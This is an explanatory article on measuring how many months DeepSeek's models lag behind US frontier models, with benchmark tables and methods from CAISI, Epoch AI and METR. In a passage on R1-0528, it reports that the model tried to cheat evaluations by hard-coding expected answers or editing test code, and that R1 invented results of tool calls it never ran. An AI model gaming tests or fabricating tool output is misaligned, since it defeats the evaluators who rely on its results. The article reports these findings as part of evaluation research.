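# How far DeepSeek's models lag behind US frontier models: government and independent measurements

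## What does it mean to say that a DeepSeek model is eight months behind?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. It builds large language models, which are used in chatbots and in software agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Its V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention around the start of 2025, and since then governments, research groups and testing firms have tried to measure how far DeepSeek trails the leading American developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They usually give the gap in months. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

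The frontier at a given date consists of the most capable models that developers have publicly released, even if laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. The lag is the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a DeepSeek model matching it. "Eight months behind" means that in late April 2026 V4 Pro performed roughly as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. It is not a forecast that DeepSeek will match today's best US model in eight months, which would follow only if DeepSeek kept exactly the pace that the US laboratories had kept.

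### DeepSeek's models and the chip rules

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives the dates of its releases. The main ones are:

- **26 December 2024:** V3, a general-purpose model.
- **20 January 2025:** R1, DeepSeek's first reasoning model to draw wide notice. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers.
- **28 May 2025:** R1-0528, an update of R1. The suffix is the date.
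- **21 August 2025:** V3.1, a single model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode.
- **1 December 2025:** V3.2, after an experimental version on 29 September.
- **24 April 2026:** V4, in a larger version (V4 Pro) and a smaller one (V4 Flash). These were previews. The finished Flash followed on 31 July and the finished Pro on 13 August.
- **10 September 2026:** V4.1 Flash, the smallest model of a new family, with an update on 17 October. By mid-November DeepSeek had listed no V4.1 Pro.

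DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means DeepSeek publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. DeepSeek offers V4.1 Flash, for instance, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence. The leading US models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's app or programming interface. Open weights help evaluators such as CAISI, which downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own cloud servers, so it knows exactly which model it tested.

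Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average somewhat less than a word. Developers charge by the token, and a model that uses more tokens on a problem tends to solve more of them, so a fair test has to control how many tokens each model can use. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from another Chinese developer, describes how CAISI does this. On two of its harder software and hacking tests, each model gets a million "weighted" tokens per task. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%.

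The lag matters politically because of the chip export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, without a licence. Nvidia, the main supplier, then made versions for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly. The department extended the limits to the H800 in October 2023 and has changed the rules several times since. One purpose of the controls was to hold back Chinese AI, so both their supporters and their critics have treated the length of the lag as evidence.

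### Who measures the gap

Two of the evaluators are government bodies. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart and focuses on dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

The other measurements come from private organizations. Epoch AI, a research group, combines published benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, runs its own set of benchmarks and averages the results into an Intelligence Index. METR, a research non-profit, measures tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Arena is a public leaderboard where users see two answers to the same prompt and vote for the better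 one.

These organisations measure different things. A model can do well in Arena votes and still fail at an eight-hour programming job. Not all of them publish a lag, and in several cases other people calculate it from the organisations' published scores and release dates.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a real problem report from a software project and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Some benchmarks are held-out, meaning their tasks are not public and models are unlikely to have trained on them.

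Benchmark results are usually percentages, which are hard to compare because going from 50% to 55% is not the same achievement as going from 94% to 99%. Once several models score in the high nineties on an old benchmark, it no longer separates them. Evaluators also rarely have results for every model on every test.

CAISI's way round this comes from school examinations. Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table with a row for each student, a column for each question, and a right or wrong answer in each cell. From that table it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, both at once. CAISI puts AI models in the place of students and benchmark tasks in the place of questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which each task has only one property, its difficulty. The probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

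P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the difference is zero and the model succeeds half the time. If ability is well above difficulty, the probability approaches 1. The analyst then uses a computer to search for the values of θ and δ that best fit the whole table.

Only the difference θ − δ enters the formula, so the zero point and the unit of the scale are free choices. CAISI stretches the scale until 400 points multiply the odds of success by 10. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. Chess ratings follow the same convention, which is why CAISI labels its scores "Elo", after the inventor of those ratings. (Its May report describes 200 points as a threefold increase. That is the same scale,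 since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.) In these units the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400)).

On this scale, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a leading US model of April 2026, at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, so V4 Pro solves the task about 7% of the time.

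The same 460-point gap produces different gaps in success rate on easier and harder tasks. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, its odds of success are 99 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 7 to 1, or a success rate of about 88%. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time, V4 Pro succeeds 39% of the time. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds only 10% of the time, V4 Pro succeeds less than 1% of the time, so their scores on a benchmark of such tasks would differ by about nine percentage points. A benchmark made up of very easy or very hard tasks will therefore show two models close together even if the underlying gap is wide, while tasks of medium difficulty will show them further apart.

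Each score has an error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

A bigger worry is the assumption that one number describes a model. Under the one-parameter formula, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task, in mathematics or hacking, are 14 times V4 Pro's. That cannot be literally true, because both models scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's own results. The 14 is better read as an average over areas with small and large gaps, and it depends on how they are weighted. CAISI weighted five areas equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each area equally.

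The method may also not suit the data. Examination boards typically fit item response models to thousands of test-takers, while CAISI had only 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing for which statisticians developed the standard methods. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but a weaker one of the exact distance between two models, which the lag depends on.

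Epoch's index applies a similar idea to coarser data, using each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks, which Epoch links through models that have taken more than one of them. If a model scores 80% on one test and 20% on another, the second is probably harder. With enough of these overlaps, Epoch can compare two models that never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one for slope. The expected score is again an S-shaped function of capability minus difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as models improve.

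The units are arbitrary here too. Epoch AI fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the data determine every other score. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025. Unlike a CAISI point, it does not represent a fixed change in the odds, because the slopes differ from benchmark to benchmark. ECI gaps therefore can't be compared numerically with CAISI gaps. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very good in its own field.

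### From scores to months

With a common scale in hand, there are three ways to express how far one model is behind another.

The **score gap** is the difference between two models' scores on the same date. It is the easiest measure to compute, but converting it into a lag requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 7-point gap equals six months at the first rate and fourteen months at the second.

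The **matching method** counts the months between the release of a DeepSeek model and that of an earlier US model with about the same score. CAISI used this method to match V4 Pro to GPT-5.

The **trend-line method** fits one straight line to the US scores over time and another to the Chinese scores, then measures the horizontal distance between them. CAISI fits its lines by least squares and includes only frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason. It counts a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. For V4 Pro, CAISI used both this method and matching, and each gave a lag of about eight months.

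They do not always agree so neatly. Take GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Its ECI score is 152.0. The best US score that day belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, so the score gap was 10.5 points. The lag depends on the rule:

| Rule | US reference point | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's match, on CAISI's own tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
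| Last day on which the best US model scored no higher, on the ECI | 17 November 2025 | 7 months |
| Release of the best US frontier model that it outscored, on the ECI | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 8 months |
| Day on which the US trend line reached the same score, on the ECI | about 26 September 2025 | 9 months |

The first row differs from the others because CAISI used different tests. The other three use identical scores but still span nearly two months, because the frontier moves in jumps. The best US score stayed at 150.3 from 7 October to 17 November 2025, and the next day Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 falls between the two, so the level it reached can reasonably be dated to either the start or the end of that pause. The trend line smooths out the jumps. It passes 152.0 in late September 2025, before any US model had scored that high, because the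 best US scores were slightly below trend that autumn.

The choice of US model also matters, because a match gives a lag behind the frontier only if that model was at the frontier when it was released. The US model with the score closest to GLM-5.2's is Grok 4.20, which xAI released in February 2026. Matching to it would give a lag of four months, but Grok 4.20 was well behind the best US models when it came out.

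If the Chinese trend line is less steep than the American one, the lag, which is the horizontal distance between them, grows as capability rises, so a figure for the lag means little without a date. CAISI draws a 95% band around each line to show the range of straight trends that the data allow. These bands matter because each country has only a handful of frontier models.

A model's lag also grows after its release. If a DeepSeek model comes out eight months behind and DeepSeek releases nothing for the next four months, its best model is then twelve months behind, even without a new measurement. A model's lag is shortest on the day of release, so an average over all days will be longer.

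DeepSeek's lag is sometimes longer than China's, and on the same scale it can't be shorter, because the best Chinese model is always at least as good as DeepSeek's best. CAISI also tests other Chinese developers' models, and in November 2025 it judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

### Epoch's seven months and its four months

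On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the last day on which the leading US model scored the same or lower, and counts the time between. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The seven-month figure is an average over all days, so it includes the time between Chinese releases.

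The 14-month gap comes from early in the record. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until DeepSeek's V2 in May 2024. In a related analysis, Epoch AI counted V2 as level with GPT-4, although V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, because a difference that small could be noise.

The seven-month average uses data through December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On Epoch's more recent scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 overtook it in January 2026, about nine months after o3's release.

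Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. In October 2025 it put the open-weight lag at only 3.5 months, half the Chinese lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. Part of the difference is that some open-weight models are not Chinese. In July 2024 Meta, an American company, released Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch rated on par with the best closed model of the day, so the open-weight gap was zero for a while. The two analyses also have different rules for a tie. The Chinese one allows a one-point difference, while the open-weight one allows any difference that is not statistically significant.

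By 2026, American open-weight models were no longer competing for the lead. Between 1 January and 28 May, the open-weight lead passed from DeepSeek V3.2 to Kimi K2.5, then to Z.ai's GLM-5.1, and then to Kimi K2.6, all Chinese models. Over that period, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 ECI points.

Those two numbers do not fit together easily. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months:

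8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

The 8-point gap and the 14-point trend come from different versions of the index, which is one possible explanation for the discrepancy. Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35 on the page with the 8-point gap and 161.71 on the page with the 14-point trend, which uses data from 1 September 2026. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in both versions, so the gap between the two models' scores grew by a quarter, though neither model changed.

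The mismatch grows when both numbers come from the same version of the scores. On the September scores, the average gap over the same five months is about 9.2 points, or just under eight months at 14 points a year. The older scores also give eight months, since the gap is 8 points and the frontier rose about 12 points in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5 Pro. So the true discrepancy is between four months and eight.

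Most of it comes from how Epoch decides that a model has caught up. Because its scores are uncertain, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient, because a model that is probably worse than GPT-5 can still pass if it is not clearly worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

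The other two months or so come from using a trend line instead of the actual release dates of US models. Epoch's day-by-day count starts from the last day before a better US model appeared. A trend line usually reaches the same level earlier, for the reason that GLM-5.2 illustrates. Thirteen models in turn held the reasoning-era frontier between September 2024 and June 2026, nearly eight weeks apart on average, and half that interval accounts for about a month. The frontier also climbed faster than its long-run average in early 2026, at about 18 points a year on the September scores, so dividing by 14 points a year slightly overstates the time. Rounding probably accounts for the rest.

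Of the three figures, six months comes closest to measuring how long it takes to reach the same level. The four-month figure measures only how recent a frontier model has to be before the data can show that it is better. Noisier scores shorten this lag, because a model with few benchmark results and a wide margin of error is more likely to count as "not significantly worse". Epoch thinks four months may be too low for a different reason. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on the public ones that make up most of the index, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests.

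## How far behind were V3 and R1 when they were released?

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is V3's base model with further training to reason at length, so the two share most of their development but have different American counterparts. V3's were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, and R1's were OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1.

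Measured by release dates, V3 was about six months behind on long autonomous tasks and probably closer on exam-style tests. R1 was six weeks to four months behind on most measures, but about eight months behind on a test of AI research.

### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

DeepSeek tested both models itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give these scores, in per cent:

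| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | V3 (Dec 2024) | o1 (Dec 2024) | R1 (Jan 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
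| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 32.9 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes an earlier and longer comparison, in which V3 beat GPT-4o on 20 of 22 benchmarks. That version of GPT-4o dates from 13 May 2024, seven and a half months before V3.

V3 also beat the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 of the 22, but that count understates the lag by suggesting it was two months or less. Several of the wins were near ties, such as 88.5 to 88.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, while Claude was nine points ahead on software repairs and six on science questions. At least one of V3's leads also depended on the dates of the problems. V3 led Claude by 40.5 to 36.3 on LiveCodeBench problems from August to November 2024, but Claude came out ahead when DeepSeek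 extended the set to January 2025 for the R1 paper.

V3's big leads were in mathematics, partly because DeepSeek had trained it on worked solutions written by an internal version of R1. In a trial on V3's predecessor, V2.5, this kind of training raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and doubled the average length of an answer. V3 therefore worked somewhat like a reasoning model, and its mathematics scores overstate how well it compared with GPT-4o and Claude in general.

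By the time DeepSeek released V3, the frontier had moved on to reasoning models, which DeepSeek had not yet released. DeepSeek's table for V3 includes no reasoning models, although o1-preview had been available since 12 September and o1 since 5 December. On AIME, o1 scored twice as high as V3.

Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI score of 136.5, slightly above o1-preview's 135.3 and the October Claude's 134.1. Matching V3 to o1-preview would give a lag of three and a half months. But Epoch pools the original V3 with a better version from March 2025. On the Intelligence Index, the original scored 46 in December and the update about 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025). The original V3 was therefore probably further behind than its ECI score suggests.

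### V3 on long tasks

The best outside test of V3 at the time came from METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), which tested the model on 83 tasks in areas such as hacking, AI research and general software engineering. In each task, the model had to work at a command line, using the results of each step to decide what to do next. METR had timed human experts on most of the tasks, which took them between five minutes and eight hours.

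V3's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time, was slightly over 30 minutes, about the same as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was well ahead of GPT-4o and behind o1 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic released the June version on 20 June 2024, six months before V3. That gap matches the lag METR reported. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a slightly longer lag of 7 to 10 months.

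METR also ran V3 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems such as making a training program run faster. With eight hours per problem, V3 did about as well as a human expert at the 24th percentile. The closest US model was Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, so V3 lagged by nearly ten months on these problems.

V3's high scores on public exams probably reflected real ability rather than training on the answers, though it was weaker on long tasks. METR checked for memorisation on GPQA by having o1 paraphrase the questions and by obtaining 18 further questions that the benchmark's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished questions. Eighteen questions is a small sample, but a model that had memorised the answers should have done worse on both sets.

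### R1 against o1-preview and o1

R1's published scores were close to o1's on almost every benchmark. R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench. It was four points behind on GPQA and 17 behind on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall more than reasoning. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions.

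If R1 matched o1, it was six and a half weeks behind, counting from o1's release on 5 December, or five weeks behind, counting from 17 December, the date of the o1 version DeepSeek used in its comparison. If R1 matched o1-preview instead, the lag was just over four months.

Epoch AI's scores, as of December 2025, put R1 between the two:

- **o1-preview:** 135.3, with a likely range of 130.1 to 138.5
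- **R1:** 139.3, with a range of 136.9 to 141.2
- **o1:** 142.3, with a range of 140.0 to 143.9

R1's range overlaps with those of both OpenAI models, so the index doesn't show which was the closer match. R1 had passed the September 2024 level but probably hadn't reached the December level. Epoch's minimum gap of four months for Chinese models matches the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. But Epoch's written rule, applied to these scores, would start the count the day before o1's release and give a gap of about six weeks.

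R1 did better on other measures at launch. Artificial Analysis scored it at 60 on its Intelligence Index, 14 points above V3, and described it as the first open-weight reasoning model to compete with o1. R1 showed no lag in Arena's ranking adjusted for the style and length of answers, where it tied for first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025.

METR's results were less flattering. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives R1 a time horizon of slightly over 35 minutes, based on 76 tasks, nearly all of them from the V3 test. R1 did a little better than o1-preview and much worse than the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lag on these tasks was therefore a little over four months.

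On RE-Bench, R1 did no better than V3 or GPT-4o, which is a lag of eight months if counted from the first version of GPT-4o. R1 needed 16 hours per problem to get about as far as o1 did in one hour. METR counts the best of 32 separate half-hour attempts as 16 hours, so R1's result came more from many tries than from sustained work.

METR described the best open-weight models as level with the state of the art seven months earlier. The match with o1-preview suggests a shorter lag, since o1-preview came out four months before R1 and just under six months before METR's report of 5 March. METR may have been allowing for the poor RE-Bench result. The lag METR reported grew from six months to seven between its two reports, but the lag between release dates on the main set of tasks shrank from six months to four.

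### Why R1 was better at exams than at long tasks

The two kinds of test differ most on the step from V3 to R1. The reasoning training doubled the AIME score, from 39% to 80%, but raised the time horizon on METR's tasks only from just under 33 minutes (V3's figure on the revised set) to just over 35. The horizon of frontier models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, so that gain equalled less than three weeks of frontier progress. METR found this striking because o1-preview had improved on GPT-4o by much more.

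Most of the explanation lies in how DeepSeek trained R1. Guo and colleagues describe the method most fully for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner. The model writes 16 answers to a question that has a checkable solution, such as a mathematics problem. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the 16. The size of the push is

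A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's own mark. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and each earns one point. (This ignores a second reward, for correct formatting.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Rare successes on hard questions count for most.

The method needs a very large number of marked answers. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A program can check the final line of a mathematics problem almost instantly. Checking a change to a large piece of software means running the project's tests. If each check took ten minutes, checking that many answers would need about a hundred years of machine time.

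DeepSeek says it did little of this training on software engineering because these checks are slow, and that R1 therefore improved little on V3 in that area. Agents work mainly by using tools, and DeepSeek says R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators.

METR's reviewers saw that R1 sometimes "called" a tool inside its chain of thought without running it, then made up the result. It sometimes gave no command, or several, when the set-up required exactly one. It was also bad at recovering from its own mistakes, and would repeatedly try to repair a program when starting over would have worked better.

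Such faults do little damage in an exam, where the model gives one answer and stops, but they add up over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error completes a 30-step task about 21% of the time (0.95 to the power of 30).

DeepSeek's own SWE-bench Verified score made the gap look much smaller. DeepSeek reported 49.2% for R1 using Agentless, a program that leads the model through fixed steps of finding the bug, writing possible fixes and choosing one, so the model never has to decide what to do next. When CAISI later tested it as an agent, the original R1 solved only 25.4% of the tasks, so the software result depended heavily on the set-up. On the GPQA exam, CAISI's score of 72.6% was close to DeepSeek's 71.5%.

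CAISI's results also show where R1 had the most ground to make up. It ran R1 alongside GPT-5, which came out nearly seven months later. The last column divides GPT-5's odds of success by R1's:

| Test | Type | R1 | GPT-5 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | 87.5% | 89.8% | 1.3 |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice questions | 72.6% | 86.9% | 2.5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 75.0% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
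| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 58.3% | 91.9% | 8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent: software repairs | 25.4% | 63.0% | 5.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Agent: hacking | 26.7% | 65.6% | 5.2 |
| Cybench | Agent: hacking | 16.7% | 73.5% | 13.8 |

These gaps don't measure R1's lag at release, because GPT-5 did not exist in January 2025. As one would expect, they are smallest on the two multiple-choice tests and by far the largest on Cybench. The mathematics result is less expected. R1 had been level with o1 in mathematics, its best subject, but it fell behind quickly. By August, its gap to the best US model on one set of competition problems was wider than its gap on software repairs.

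METR and CAISI may have understated what R1 could do as an agent. R1 had no built-in way to issue commands when METR tested it, so METR improvised one, and less than a week of adjustments to the set-up noticeably improved results on practice tasks. METR also guessed that basic training for agent work could raise the scores significantly. If that was right, R1's weakness as an agent had more to do with what DeepSeek had trained it for than with the limits of the underlying model. The lag at release still has to be measured using the version available in January 2025, which lacked that training.

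### Why R1's lag was so short

R1's lag was short partly because OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model only four months earlier. Any model that reached the level of a reasoning model in January 2025 was at most four months behind, because there was no older reasoning model to compare it with. The same gap in ability would have produced a longer lag if reasoning models had existed for two years.

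New methods also tend to give their largest gains early, when a follower can get them with little computing. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a single training run. DeepSeek says all the reasoning training for R1 and R1-Zero, including preparing the data, took 147,000 H800 chip-hours. V3 had taken 2.8 million, at a reported cost of $5.6 million. Once DeepSeek had a strong base model, catching up on reasoning took about 5% more computing, not counting failed experiments.

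Guo and colleagues say V3 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because its training data included web pages with many answers those models had written. They say they did not include this material on purpose.

Comparing release dates also leaves out models that each company had built but not released. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 146.8, more than seven points above R1. Because it was unreleased, o3 does not count towards the frontier of January 2025, but OpenAI was further ahead than the comparison with o1 suggests. DeepSeek also had an unreleased model, an internal version of R1 that it was already using to train V3. The actual gap between the two companies that winter depends on how good that internal version was, and DeepSeek has not published scores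 for it.

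## How far behind were the models DeepSeek released after R1 in 2025?

DeepSeek released three more major models in 2025: R1-0528 on 28 May, V3.1 on 21 August and V3.2 on 1 December. On Epoch AI's index, R1-0528 was about six months behind, V3.1 about eight and a half, and V3.2 about seven and a half, counting from the last day on which the best US model scored no higher than the DeepSeek model. R1 was six weeks behind by the same measure, so DeepSeek fell further behind over the year. Some other measurements, mostly on exam-style tests, put these models much closer to the frontier.

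### R1-0528

R1-0528 has the same architecture as R1 and improved on it entirely through post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to reason and follow instructions. Artificial Analysis scored R1-0528 at 68 on its Intelligence Index, eight points above R1. That tied DeepSeek with Google for second place among AI labs, behind OpenAI. Artificial Analysis put the American lead over China at less than three months. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, so a tie with that model implies a lag of two months.

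At the time, the index averaged seven tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard academic questions), two mathematics tests and two programming tests. METR measured a much longer lag using tests that require a model to plan and carry out long jobs, which none of these seven do.

METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and estimated its time horizon at success rates of 50% and 80%:

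| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18 | 3.2 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29 | 4.6 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 | 6.0 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 54 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 | 20.4 |
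| **R1-0528** | 28 May 2025 | 31 | 3.8 |

(R1's horizon is shorter here than in METR's March report, which used fewer tasks.)

R1-0528's time horizon of 31 minutes falls between those of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which puts it six to seven months behind. METR likewise concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. DeepSeek's horizon grew by four minutes in the four months after R1, while the best US horizon rose from 39 minutes to 92 over roughly the same period.

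At 80% reliability, R1-0528 did slightly worse than R1 and fell between the two oldest models in the table, a lag of eight and a half to eleven months. That figure deserves less weight, because METR's range for R1-0528's 80% horizon is 1 to 11 minutes. The range for its 50% horizon is also wide, at 13 to 64 minutes, and taken literally allows any lag between six weeks and eleven months. But part of the width comes from METR's choice of tasks, which were largely the same for all the models, so the models' order is more certain than the ranges suggest.

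METR may have underrated DeepSeek's models. It spent about one working day per model trying to get good performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists most of its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships with the developer, and its DeepSeek tests as done without company involvement. METR also accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosting companies. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, warns that such hosts sometimes slightly degrade open models' performance, which would make the gap look larger.

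Cheating made little difference to METR's result for R1-0528. METR found 15 cheating attempts in the model's 1,048 runs, the most of the six DeepSeek and Alibaba models it tested. The model typically wrote the expected answers into its program or edited the test code. METR gave no credit for runs its monitor flagged, but 15 runs are only 1.4% of the total.

On Epoch AI's index, R1-0528's lag depends on whether its score of 141.8 counts as level with o1's 142.3. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and no US model beat it until Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. R1-0528 was therefore nearly six months behind if it fell short of o1, but only two months behind if the two were level. Epoch counts scores within one point as ties, which favours the shorter lag, although the shortest lag it has published for any Chinese model is four months.

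### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

According to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, CAISI published the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with US frontier models by a government agency on 30 September 2025. CAISI was following America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI policy programme, which directs it to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a wider task that also covers the adoption of foreign models, their security and the state of international competition.

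CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, and gpt-oss is an open-weight model. The OpenAI models were about two weeks old when DeepSeek released V3.1, and Opus 4 was three months old.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). An appendix defined the weighted tokens that CAISI still uses.

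The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI also used the 13 performance benchmarks to compare costs, and found that GPT-5 mini did about as well as V3.1 at 35% lower cost. It found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack and jailbreak than the US models and more likely to repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI reprinted eight of the capability results in December 2025. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and the last column divides GPT-5's odds of success by V3.1's:

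| Test | Area | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.2 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 1.1 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 1.5 |
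| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 1.7 |
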